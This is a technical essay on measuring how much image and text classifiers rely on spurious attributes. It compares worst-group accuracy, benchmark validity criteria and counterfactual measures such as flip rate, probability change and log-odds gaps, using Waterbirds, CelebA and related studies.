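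A gap in accuracy between groups can mislead when it comes from a spurious correlation with an attribute other than the one that defines the groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case, in which a model that diagnosed disease from chest X-rays was more accurate for one sex than for the other. Researchers tried resampling the data by sex and altering the sex-specific regions of the images, but neither closed the gap. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these appeared at different rates in men and women. When the test data were balanced for drains and wires, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

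### High worst-group accuracy with reliance

Classifier D gets 80% of the images in every group right whatever the background. On another 10% it predicts the bird type that matches the background, and on the last 10% it predicts the opposite type, so it labels a bird on water a landbird. Following the background gives the right answer when the background matches the bird, and opposing it gives the right answer when it doesn't, so D's accuracy is 90% in every group.

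D beats B by 5 points on both average and worst-group accuracy. But moving every bird to the other background would change a fifth of D's answers. Its accuracy on the edited images would still be 90%, because a tenth of the images would go from right to wrong and another tenth from wrong to right.

The same arithmetic applies to any classifier with two classes. Let $u$ be the share of birds in a class that it gets right only on the matching background, and $v$ the share that it gets right only on the other one. If the two groups contain similar photographs of birds, then

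$$\text{gap between the two group accuracies} = u - v, \qquad \text{share of answers that change} = u + v.$$

For D, $u$ and $v$ are both 0.1, so the gap is zero, but the share of changed answers, known as the flip rate, is 0.2. For A, $u$ is 1 and $v$ is 0, so the gap and the flip rate are both 1.

High worst-group accuracy limits how much a classifier can rely on the background, under the same assumption about the photographs. With two classes, whenever an answer changes with the background, either the old answer or the new one is wrong. A classifier that is right 90% of the time on each background can therefore change at most 20% of its answers, and D is at that limit. At 99% accuracy the limit would be 2%, which is low enough to rule out heavy reliance. At B's 85% the limit is 30%, so B's group accuracies alone couldn't show that B ignores the background.

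### How likely cancellation is

Exact cancellation like D's is probably rare. When 95% of training backgrounds match the bird, following the background reduces ERM's training loss far more than opposing it would, so its mistakes should mostly come from following it. The linear classifier in the model of graded cues could not behave like D, because it gives the background the same weight in every image, and any such weight favours one kind of image over the other. D's behaviour requires the background's effect to depend on the bird. A neural network can learn this dependence, but there is no obvious reason for the effects to be equal and opposite.

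Partial cancellation is more plausible, especially in classifiers trained with a mitigation method. Giving extra weight to waterbirds on land and landbirds on water rewards a network for getting those images right by any means, including treating a water background as evidence for a landbird in certain kinds of picture. How often this happens can't be determined from group accuracies.

Reliance can also stay hidden when the minority groups are easier to classify. Suppose a classifier follows the background on a random tenth of images and uses the bird on the rest. If it recognises 85% of birds on their usual background, where following the background gives the right answer, its accuracy there is 10% + 0.9 × 85%, or 86.5%. If the birds on unusual backgrounds are closer to the camera and it recognises 96% of them, its accuracy there is 0.9 × 96%, or about 86.5%, because following the background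 gives the wrong answer. This is the reverse of C's situation, and it can arise simply because the minority groups have better photographs.

### Small groups

Even a gap that would show reliance may be impossible to measure with few images. If B gets 21 of the 25 waterbirds on land right, the 95% Wilson interval (a standard confidence interval for a proportion) runs from 65% to 94%. If C gets 15 right, its interval runs from 41% to 77%. These intervals overlap even though the true accuracies are 25 points apart, and B and D would be even harder to distinguish. Measuring an accuracy of 85% to within 3 points takes about 540 images. Because the group makes up 2.5% of this test set, the whole set would need nearly 22,000.

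Reporting the lowest group accuracy also biases the result downwards, as in the SpuCoSun example. B's true accuracy is 85% in every group, but its measured worst-group accuracy would average about 80% over repeated test sets of this size. A reader could mistake that drop for reliance. This problem is probably common in medicine and other safety-critical domains, where data are often scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares correction methods on highly limited data because of this scarcity.

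Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, tested classifiers on tweets divided into 16 groups by four labels (hateful, abusive, spam and normal) and four varieties of English. Some groups had few test examples, so the researchers merged all groups with fewer than 100 into one before looking for the lowest accuracy. Merging makes the figure more reliable, but it can hide a classifier's complete failure on one small group.

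A group can also be empty. In a skin cancer dataset used by Le and colleagues, 8,349 of the 17,881 benign images show coloured patches stuck to the skin, but none of the 2,513 malignant images do. A classifier could learn that a patch means a benign lesion, and the dataset had no images that would expose this. Le and colleagues created some for validation by digitally adding patches to malignant images, away from the lesion.

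### Mislabelled birds and changes within a group

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports that three species labelled as waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset are really landbirds. With corrected labels, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 94.1% instead of 90.6%. That 3.5-point difference is larger than the differences between most of the leading methods in the paper's comparison.

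Their paper is mainly about a different weakness of group DRO, which protects against changes in how common each group is but assumes that the kind of images within each group stays the same. Jo and colleagues tested this by changing what the minority group contained. In their shifted Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test. In shifted CelebA, none of the blond men wore glasses in training, but all did in the test.

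They compared their own method with four existing ones, Group DRO, PDE, LISA and a version of DFR. LISA trains on blends of images that have the same label but different attributes, or the same attribute but different labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | Shifted Waterbirds | CelebA | Shifted CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 91.7% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
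| LISA | 89.2% | 79.1% | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| DFR | 90.2% | 89.2% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 84.4% | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Hierarchical method | 90.8% | 93.7% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

Only LISA and PDE dropped notably on Waterbirds, although Jo and colleagues write that most of the compared methods did. LISA lost 10 points, DFR lost one and Group DRO gained one. Jo and colleagues attribute the gain to the mislabelled species, because correcting the labels in the original data turns it into a loss, from 94.1% on the original data to 91.7% on the shifted data.

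The results on CelebA are more worrying. All four existing methods lost around 30 points or more on the worst group, while their average accuracy hardly changed. Group DRO's average, for example, fell from 92.6% to 92.4%. Testing only on the original CelebA would not have revealed the losses on the worst group.

The new method lets the images in each group vary during training. It represents each image by the features $z(x)$ that the network computes before its last layer, and trains on the worst features within a small distance of the real ones:

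$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\beta}\ \sum_{g} \beta_g\; \mathbb{E}_{g}\!\left[\max_{\|z' - z(x)\| \le \epsilon_g} \text{loss}(z', y)\right], \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{m_g}}$$

Here the $\beta_g$ are group weights that add up to 1, $\mathbb{E}_g$ is the average over group $g$, and $m_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. If every $\epsilon_g$ is zero, this is Group DRO. Small groups get a larger distance because a few images don't represent a group well. On the original Waterbirds, the distance for the 56 waterbirds on land would be about eight times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The method did best on all the shifted datasets, though it still lost 18 points on CelebA.

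These drops don't show what the classifiers relied on. Removing blond men with glasses from the training set creates a new correlation, because every man with glasses in the remaining images has dark hair. A network could have learned to use the glasses, or it could have been bad at an unfamiliar kind of face. The group labels record only hair colour and gender, so worst-group accuracy is equally low in both cases.

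### Which attributes define the groups

The choice of groups can hide reliance on an attribute that the analyst has labelled. Suppose someone divides the invented test set by background but not by type of bird. Classifier A is right on 475 of the 500 images with water and 475 of the 500 with land, so its accuracy is 95% in both groups. This hides its reliance on the background because each group contains both types of bird, and following the background helps with one type and hurts with the other.

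In one experiment, Alloula and colleagues used the task of telling even handwritten digits from odd ones. The background was black or white and matched the label in 87.5% of the training images. The digits were red or green, and their colour had no correlation with the label. However, the background matched the label in 95% of the images with one digit colour and 80% of those with the other.

On test data without any of these correlations, the ERM classifier's accuracy fell to 69.8%. Its accuracy differed by only 0.8 points between the two background colours, but by 19.4 points between the two digit colours. An analyst looking for the attribute with the largest gap would have attributed the drop to digit colour. The gaps varied by about 10 points over three training runs. For chest X-rays, by contrast, the gap was 22 points for the spurious attribute, a pacemaker, and 5 points for the other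 attribute, the patient's sex.

Training on the wrong groups usually doesn't help. Reweighting by digit colour, for instance, can't remove the correlation between background and label, because the two match in at least 80% of images of either colour. Alloula and colleagues compared groupings for Group DRO and resampling, and measured accuracy on the value of the second attribute, such as digit colour or sex, where the model did worse. This accuracy averaged 70.5% for ERM and 69.4% when training used groups based on the second attribute alone. It rose to 77.9% with groups based on the label and the spurious attribute, and to 79.2% with groups based on all three. When the spurious attribute is the presence of a pacemaker, balancing the training data by label and pacemaker may therefore improve accuracy for the worse-served sex more than balancing by sex alone.

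Their explanation, like the earlier account of average accuracy, is based on the mix of groups. Mitigation worked well when reweighting the groups could bring the training mix close to the unbiased test mix. It was also fairly robust to errors in the group labels. Performance fell when more than 10% of the labels were wrong, but Group DRO and resampling still did better than ERM.

Zhou and colleagues found a more extreme failure by deliberately dividing the CelebA training set into poorly chosen groups. They put all the blond women in one group and all the blond men in the other, then split the dark-haired people between the two. The second group contained 1,387 blond men, 1,387 dark-haired men and 48,749 dark-haired women. Group DRO can only raise the weight of that group as a whole, so emphasising the blond men also emphasises 35 times as many dark-haired women. Group DRO's worst-group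 accuracy on the four usual test groups was 86.1% with the correct training groups but 42.9% with these, close to ERM's 40.1%.

Zhou and colleagues could measure this failure because they kept the correct groups for testing. If the test groups had the same make-up as the training groups, blond men would be 2.7% of the second group. A classifier that got 60% of them wrong would lose only 1.6 points of accuracy in that group, and its worst-group accuracy could still be very high. Ye and colleagues add that a method may suppress a model's reliance on the labelled attribute while the model comes to rely on an unlabelled one.

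### Choosing classifiers by worst-group accuracy

Group labels also affect the results when they are used to choose settings, as the losses of 10 to 24 points without them showed. In Le and colleagues' comparison, four methods that use group labels only in validation have worst-group accuracies of 89.8% to 93.0% on Waterbirds. Three methods that use no group labels in training or validation have lower accuracies. PRUSC, Le and colleagues' own method, removes about half the connections of a trained network and reaches 82.5%. A variant of DFR that retrains the last layer on a class-balanced set chosen by clustering reaches 75.5%, barely above ERM's 74.9%. DCWP, another pruning method, reaches 66.4%.

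Group labels account for only part of the difference, because the figures for the first four methods come from the papers that introduced them. On CelebA, PRUSC's 89.7% is about as good as the best of those four. But a method described as needing no group labels may still use them for validation, so this is worth checking.

Worst-group accuracy is also weaker evidence about reliance when researchers use it to choose a classifier. Suppose they train 50 classifiers and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They will favour classifiers that were lucky on the smallest group. A separate test set removes that luck from the reported figure. However, they will also favour classifiers with balanced group accuracies, and they can't tell from test accuracy whether the balance comes from ignoring the background, as in B, or from cancellation, as in D.

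### Whether the benchmarks measure the same thing

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that different benchmarks often rank methods differently by worst-group accuracy. If worst-group accuracy measured how well a method prevents the use of spurious attributes, one would expect the rankings to be roughly the same. In results published by Yang and colleagues, DFR was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a dataset of animals, plants and objects in settings such as grass, rock or dim light. Across all the methods, the two benchmarks were negatively correlated, and even Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly.

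Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- **ERM failure.** An ERM classifier should be much less accurate on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its group accuracies.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies, as measured by the standard deviation over methods.
- **Convergent validity.** A benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

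The last criterion requires a measure of similarity. They argue that a benchmark's behaviour depends on how often the label and the attribute occur together, how easily a model can learn the attribute, and how hard the intended task is. Mutual information, a common measure of how strongly two variables are associated, captures only the first of these. If someone replaced every Waterbirds background with random noise but kept the old background labels, the mutual information would stay the same, even though a model could no longer use the background as a shortcut.

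Their alternative, $K$, compares two trained models:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{RW})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{ERM})}$$

$X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}$ and $Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}$ are the inputs and correct labels of the worst test group. $M_{ERM}$ is a model trained by ERM, and $M_{RW}$ is the same model trained with reweighting. $K$ is high if reweighting makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable. The published values range from −0.47 for NICO++ to 2.39 for CelebA. They are presumably averages per example, since a sum over hundreds of images would usually be much larger. If so, the value of 1.32 for Waterbirds means that the reweighted model typically gives the correct label nearly four times the probability that the ERM model does.

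$K$ changed as intended when Bell and colleagues altered the Waterbirds dataset. $K$ rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Replacing reweighting with Group DRO in the formula gave almost the same values.

$K$ also deals with the problem that C illustrates. If a group is hard only because its photographs are poor, reweighting won't help much and $K$ will be close to zero. Bell and colleagues found a real example in Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world. Earlier work had shown that vision models do worse on photographs from non-Western regions, but $K$ was low, which suggests that spurious correlations aren't the main reason. $K$ can't detect behaviour like D's, though, because it measures how well models predict the labels, not what changes their predictions.

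To assess convergent validity, Bell and colleagues measured how closely each benchmark agreed with each of the others on the methods' worst-group accuracies. They then checked whether agreement fell as the difference in $K$ grew, and treated a steeper fall as a sign of a more valid benchmark.

ImageNetBG, in which image backgrounds are meant to be the shortcut, failed all three criteria. ERM's accuracy varied little between its groups, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds. The version Bell and colleagues tested has no background labels, so its groups are simply the classes. MultiNLI failed on convergent validity. Its task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and its spurious attribute is the presence of words such as "never". Bell and colleagues stress that they are criticizing the use of MultiNLI as a benchmark for spurious correlations,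 which it was not designed to be.

They also built two datasets to test the criteria. Animals vs. Plants, whose groups are continents that a model can hardly recognise from the images, failed on convergent validity, as it should. Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with streets and farmland as backgrounds, had the same $K$ and validity score as the original. The line between passing and failing is less clear in other cases, such as discriminative power, where MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) passed with a standard deviation of 2.95 points and ImageNetBG failed with 2.16. Bell and colleagues also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because its binary gender labels reinforce harmful views about gender.

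The $K$ values partly explain the disagreement over DFR. Waterbirds is hard largely because of its spurious correlation, whereas on NICO++ reweighting made worst-group predictions worse. A method that handles backgrounds well can still do badly on NICO++, where most of the difficulty has another cause.

### Choosing a method by the most similar benchmark

Based on this, Bell and colleagues suggest that practitioners calculate $K$ for their own dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that did best there. They tested this procedure by treating each dataset in turn as the practitioner's. The table compares the resulting worst-group accuracy with that of Group DRO, which did best on average over all benchmarks, and resampling, which did best on average over the valid ones. CMNIST consists of coloured handwritten digits, and CheXpert of chest X-rays.

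| Dataset | Closest benchmark | Group DRO | Resampling | Best method on closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | 87.22% | 85.37% | 87.41% |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | 71.82% | 74.21% | 73.95% |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | 88.52% |
| CMNIST | Waterbirds | 70.83% | 70.99% | 71.09% |
| MetaShift | CMNIST | 75.90% | 80.00% | 72.31% |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | 33.33% | 35.56% | 35.56% |
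| Waterbirds | Citybirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | 86.68% |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | 58.65% | 58.81% | 59.25% |

The recipe gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of the eight datasets, but most of the gains were small. It beat Group DRO by an average of 0.35 points across all eight. It did about half a point worse on average than always using resampling, because it lost nearly 8 points on MetaShift.

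One reason is that the closest benchmark may not be very close. MetaShift has a $K$ of 0.18, and its nearest valid neighbour, CMNIST, has 0.80. The gain on Waterbirds, one of the larger ones, depended on Citybirds, a near copy of Waterbirds that Bell and colleagues had made. A practitioner with a new dataset won't usually have such a copy. Resampling looks like the safer default on these figures. Bell and colleagues also list it among the methods that do consistently well, along with reweighting, Group DRO and CRT.

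The recipe also requires group labels, so a practitioner who suspects a spurious correlation but hasn't labelled the attribute can't use it. The labels are needed to identify the worst group and to calculate the weights for the reweighted model. Errors in them also matter: $K$ became less sensitive to the spurious correlation as Bell and colleagues added errors to the labels.

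## How counterfactual measures of reliance are defined

Worst-group accuracy is misleading for classifiers C and D because it compares different birds on different backgrounds. A counterfactual measure compares a classifier's outputs on two versions of the same image, one with water behind the bird and one with land. Several such measures are in use, and they differ in which output they compare and how they average the differences. They can give conflicting results for the same classifier.

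### Counterfactual pairs and invariance

The notation comes from causal inference. Let $Z$ be the spurious attribute and $z$ one of its values (this value was written $a$ in the formula for a group, and some earlier formulas used $z$ for features). Then $X(z)$ is the input as it would have been if the attribute had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. For a photograph of a duck on a lawn, $X(\text{land})$ is the photograph itself, and $X(\text{water})$ is the photograph as it would have been if the duck had been on water. The two photographs form a counterfactual pair.

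Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, use this notation to define what it means to ignore an attribute. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } z, z'.$$

"Almost everywhere" allows exceptions with probability zero. The output $f$ can be a predicted label or a probability, and requiring the probability to be invariant is stricter. For example, a classifier whose probability of "waterbird" falls from 0.9 on a water background to 0.7 on a land background still predicts the same label. The definition formalises a common stress test, in which someone changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and checks whether a sentiment classifier's prediction changes.

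Even with all else held fixed, changing the attribute may change other parts of the input that it affects. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a very enthusiastic product reviewer, who might also write a longer and more detailed review. Similarly, a duck on a lake would probably be swimming, with its legs out of sight. A classifier that recognises ducks by their legs could then change its answer between $X(\text{land})$ and $X(\text{water})$ and fail the definition, even though it uses only the bird. Veitch and colleagues prove that, for an attribute with discrete values, the invariant predictors are exactly those that depend only on the part of the input that the attribute doesn't affect. An analyst who wants to count legs as a core feature needs a narrower counterfactual, such as the same cut-out duck pasted onto a lake.

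Ordinary data never contain both members of a pair, since each photograph has only one background. Researchers therefore have to edit or generate the missing version to measure reliance, and any errors in that version carry over into the measurement. The definitions below assume perfect pairs.

### Five measures

Each of $n$ images has two versions, $x_i(\text{w})$ on water and $x_i(\text{l})$ on land. For an image $x$, the classifier assigns probability $p(x)$ to "waterbird" and predicts the label $f(x)$.

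**Flip rate** is the share of pairs on which the predicted label changes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i(\text{w})) \neq f(x_i(\text{l}))\big]$$

The flip rate measures how often the background determines the prediction. It ignores the size of the change in probability, so a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip but one from 0.99 to 0.51 doesn't.

**Mean absolute change in probability** includes changes of both kinds:

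$$\Delta\text{Prob} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,p(x_i(\text{w})) - p(x_i(\text{l}))\,\big|$$

$\Delta\text{Prob}$ measures how far, on average, changing an image's background moves the probability in either direction. Because it averages non-negative numbers, it is zero exactly when the two probabilities are equal in every pair tested.

The name comes from Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, who define it in words as the change in the model's prediction probability when the spurious attribute in the input changes. Their definition doesn't mention absolute values, but they probably use them, because they treat a lower $\Delta\text{Prob}$ as better and add $1 - \Delta\text{Prob}$ to a score for choosing models. Without absolute values, that score would reward large negative changes. Taking the absolute value after averaging would also fit their description,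 but would give a different result for D.

**Mean signed change** omits the absolute value:

$$\text{signed change} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[p(x_i(\text{w})) - p(x_i(\text{l}))\big]$$

The average causal effect of a water background on the classifier's output shows whether water makes "waterbird" more likely overall, and by how much. Changes in opposite directions cancel.

The same formula with the true label in place of the prediction gives the attribute's average causal effect on the label. That effect is much harder to find. Researchers can measure the attribute's effect on a classifier by running the classifier on both versions, but they have to estimate its effect on the label from data that contain the spurious correlation. Kumar and colleagues estimated the effect of an author's race on the sentiment of tweets, which they expected to be zero. One of their estimators gave 0.02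 when race and sentiment were uncorrelated in the data, but 0.37 when they matched in 99% of tweets.

The order of subtraction has to be the same for every pair in terms of background, such as the output on water minus the output on land. Subtracting the output on the edited image from the output on the original would give classifier A +1 for the 500 images in the invented test set that started on water and −1 for the 500 that started on land. Its average would be zero even though the background determines every prediction.

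This slip may explain a surprising result in the same paper. Kumar and colleagues train classifiers with a penalty that is meant to make an attribute's effect on the prediction match its estimated effect $T$ on the label. For a training example $x$ and a version $x'$ with the attribute switched, the penalty is

$$\big[(p(x) - p(x')) - T\big]^2.$$

As printed, this subtracts edited from original. If half of the examples have each value of the attribute, and switching it from one value to the other changes the output by $d$, the average penalty is

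$$\tfrac{1}{2}(d - T)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-d - T)^2 = d^2 + T^2,$$

which is smallest at $d = 0$ whatever $T$ is. In one experiment on synthetic text, Kumar and colleagues deliberately set $T$ to 1 for an attribute with no true effect, and $\Delta\text{Prob}$ still stayed close to zero. They describe this as a form of self-correction and suggest that their method may only need to rank the attributes' effects correctly. If their code follows the printed formula, the arithmetic above is a simpler explanation.

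**Change in log-odds** uses a different scale for the output:

$$\ell(x) = \log\frac{p(x)}{1 - p(x)}, \qquad \text{log-odds gap}_i = \ell(x_i(\text{w})) - \ell(x_i(\text{l}))$$

The gap measures how strongly the background counts as evidence in the classifier's prediction. A gap of $\log 361$, or about 5.9, would mean that changing the background from land to water multiplies the classifier's predicted odds of a waterbird by 361. That is the correct factor for the invented test set, where the odds of a waterbird are 19 to 1 on water and 1 to 19 on land. Analysts can average the gaps with or without their signs, with the same consequences as for probabilities.

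**Change in accuracy** compares the original images $x_i$ with versions $\tilde{x}_i$ that have the other background:

$$\text{accuracy lost} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(\mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x}_i) = y_i]\Big)$$

One counterfactual measure of reliance is the drop in a classifier's accuracy when every image's background is changed. The drop depends on how many of the backgrounds matched to begin with. Classifier A's accuracy on the invented test set falls from 95% to 5%, but if only half of the backgrounds had matched, as in the Waterbirds test set, its accuracy would be 50% both before and after. Calculating the drop separately for matched and mismatched images avoids this problem.

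The accuracy lost on matched images is the $u - v$ of the previous section, but it no longer depends on the two groups containing similar photographs. Each photograph is compared with its own edited version, so C's poor photographs don't affect the result.

### The measures applied to five classifiers

The table gives these measures for the four hypothetical classifiers on the invented test set and for a fifth, E, which labels every image a waterbird. All five output a probability of either 0 or 1, so the mean absolute change equals the flip rate. The table omits the log-odds because they are infinite.

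| Classifier | Average accuracy | Flip rate | Mean signed change | Accuracy lost after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 100% | +1 | 90 points |
| B (bird only) | 85% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| C (bird only, poor photographs in one group) | 84.4% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| D (follows and opposes the background equally often) | 90% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| E (always "waterbird") | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Only the flip rate separates D from B, because D's changes in opposite directions cancel in the signed average.

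With two classes and outputs of 0 or 1, half the sum of the flip rate and the signed change is the share of images on which the classifier follows the background, and half their difference is the share on which it does the opposite. Both shares are 10% for D, while for A they are 100% and 0%. The signed change alone would make D look invariant, and the flip rate alone would not show that D's changes have no overall direction.

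D also shows that invariance is a property of individual inputs. It predicts "waterbird" for half of the images whether all the backgrounds are water or all are land. Veitch and colleagues point out that having the same distribution of outputs in both settings is a weaker condition than counterfactual invariance. D meets the weaker condition even within each type of bird, so its reliance can be detected only by comparing its predictions on the two versions of each image.

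### Reliance has to be reported beside accuracy

E has perfect scores for reliance but cannot tell birds apart. A measure based only on output changes cannot distinguish it from B, because neither classifier's output ever changes. A mitigation method could therefore lower its flip rate just by making its predictions less informative.

Combining accuracy and reliance into one number doesn't fully solve this. When they assume that the spurious attribute is known, Kumar and colleagues choose among trained models by

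$$\frac{\text{majority accuracy} + \text{minority accuracy} + (1 - \Delta\text{Prob})}{2},$$

where majority accuracy is the accuracy on images with the usual pairing and minority accuracy is the accuracy on the rest. On the invented test set, B scores 1.35, D 1.30, C 1.29, E 1.00 and A 0.50. So the useless classifier scores twice as much as A, which is right on 95% of the images. The formula treats a point of $\Delta\text{Prob}$ as worth a point of accuracy on either set of images, and there is no general reason for that exchange rate.

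Group accuracy and counterfactual measures also disagree in practice. On a dataset of tweets, Kumar and colleagues tested a method that detects spurious attributes and then adds edited copies of the training examples with the same labels. It had the highest average group accuracy (here the mean of majority and minority accuracy) of all the methods, but its $\Delta\text{Prob}$ for race was worse than ERM's, so something other than invariance must have raised its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues checked whether the extra training was responsible by halving the number of training examples used at each step. The gain remained, and they leave the cause open.

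The paper's method, AutoACER, had the lowest $\Delta\text{Prob}$ on that dataset and roughly the same accuracy as ERM. On images of rotated, coloured digits, most methods had similar group accuracies, but AutoACER had a much lower $\Delta\text{Prob}$. This is less impressive because AutoACER penalises changes in the output on edited pairs during training, and $\Delta\text{Prob}$ measures the same changes at test time. But the results do show that classifiers with nearly the same group accuracy can differ greatly in reliance.

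### The choice of scale

The probability and log-odds scales can give different answers about the same classifier. Take an image with a "waterbird" probability of 0.6 on water and 0.4 on land. The predicted label flips. Now apply the class scaling that Seo and Han used on trained classifiers, and multiply the waterbird score by 3 before comparing it with the landbird score. Rescaled so that the two scores add up to 1, the probabilities become

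$$\frac{3 \times 0.6}{3 \times 0.6 + 0.4} \approx 0.82 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3 \times 0.4}{3 \times 0.4 + 0.6} \approx 0.67.$$

Both are above 0.5, so the flip has disappeared. The table shows the effect of larger factors too.

| Factor on the waterbird score | Probability on water | Probability on land | Flip | Probability gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.81 |
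| 3 | 0.82 | 0.67 | No | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 0.93 | 0.86 | No | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.985 | No | 0.008 | 0.81 |

Every row uses the same network. A very large factor brings it close to E, and the flip and the probability gap both vanish, but the log-odds gap doesn't change.

This holds for every image and every pair of factors. Let $s_1$ multiply the waterbird score $p$ and $s_0$ the landbird score $1 - p$. Rescaling the scores to add up to 1 leaves their ratio unchanged, so the new log-odds are

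$$\ell'(x) = \log\frac{s_1\,p(x)}{s_0\,(1 - p(x))} = \ell(x) + \log\frac{s_1}{s_0}.$$

The last term is the same for both members of a pair, so it cancels:

$$\ell'(x(\text{w})) - \ell'(x(\text{l})) = \ell(x(\text{w})) - \ell(x(\text{l})).$$

The proof requires the factors to be the same for both images. Seo and Han's adaptive version chooses them separately for each image, so it can change the gap. With more than two classes, the result holds for the log ratio of any two class scores, but not in general for the odds of one class against the rest.

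Scaling the odds can also create flips. Multiplying them by 3 raises probabilities of 0.35 and 0.20 to about 0.62 and 0.43, which fall on opposite sides of 0.5. Over a whole test set, the flip rate could rise or fall. If a paper reports a lower flip rate for a mitigation method, part of the difference may come from where the method places the class boundary. Measuring log-odds as well would show whether the network responds less to the background.

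Log-odds also have weaknesses. A rise in probability from 0.999 to 0.99999 is a log-odds gap of 4.6, more than five times the gap between 0.4 and 0.6, although it would hardly ever affect a decision. A few very confident predictions can therefore dominate the average. The gaps also depend on the classifier's overall confidence. Temperature scaling, a standard adjustment that divides all the log-odds by a constant, can halve every gap without changing any predicted label. Networks that differ mainly in confidence would therefore appear to differ in reliance. Dividing the gaps by the standard deviation of the classifier's log-odds over the test set would remove this effect and still cancel class scaling.

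The flip rate seems the better measure for someone deploying a classifier with a fixed threshold, because it measures how often changing the background would change the classifier's decision. Log-odds gaps are more informative for comparing how training methods affected a network, provided the networks are similarly confident or the gaps have been adjusted for differences in confidence.

### Features that are encoded and features that are used

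Log-odds also make it possible to separate what a network encodes about the background from what it uses. In a typical two-class network, the last layer computes the log-odds as a weighted sum of features, $\ell(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$, where $h(x)$ is the list of features, $w$ the weights and $b$ a constant. For a counterfactual pair, the constant cancels:

$$\ell(x(\text{w})) - \ell(x(\text{l})) = w \cdot \big[h(x(\text{w})) - h(x(\text{l}))\big]$$

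The difference in brackets is the change in the features when the background changes. If it isn't zero, the features encode something about the background. But the background affects the classifier's output only if the weighted changes don't add up to zero.

Retraining the last layer changes $w$ but not $h$. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used this to test whether Group DRO improves $w$ or $h$. They trained networks with ERM and with Group DRO, then retrained the last layer of both with deep feature reweighting, the method of Kirichenko and colleagues. If Group DRO had learned better features of the bird, its networks should still have outperformed the ERM networks after this retraining.

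On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while Group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90%. On CelebA, ERM rose from 44% to 89%, while Group DRO stayed at about 91%. Across six image and text datasets, no method beat ERM by more than 1 or 2 points once all the networks had new last layers. Retraining also failed to improve the best Group DRO networks, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Group DRO's gain comes largely from weighting the features better rather than learning better ones.

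The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the features hardly depended on training with Waterbirds. The networks had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network that had never been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with only a new last layer, so neither ERM nor Group DRO had much room to improve the features. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. The small difference between ERM and Group DRO on CelebA is stronger evidence, because training there did improve the features of every network they tried. Both results are also worst-group accuracies, which measure reliance only indirectly.

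### Why a probe does not show reliance

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from a network's features. It doesn't need edited images, but it can only show that the features contain information about the attribute, not that the network relies on it. For example, a probe can tell water from land using the features of a bird classifier even if the classifier doesn't use the background to identify birds.

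A probe has its own weights, so it can find a change in $h$ that the classifier's weights $w$ do not pick up. Izmailov and colleagues trained probes to predict the spurious attribute before and after training networks on the task. On Waterbirds, training did not consistently make the background easier or harder to predict. Yet before training, no bird classifier existed that could rely on the background, and afterwards ERM had produced one with a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%. On CelebA, training even made gender harder to predict from many of the networks.

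A probe can also succeed when the features don't encode the attribute. Suppose a network encodes the type of bird perfectly and nothing else. On the invented test set, a probe that guesses "water" for every waterbird and "land" for every landbird is right 95% of the time. A probe given only B's predicted labels, which are right about the bird 85% of the time, could still guess the background with 81.5% accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues avoided this particular problem by testing the probe on data with equally common groups, where the type of bird carries no information about the background.

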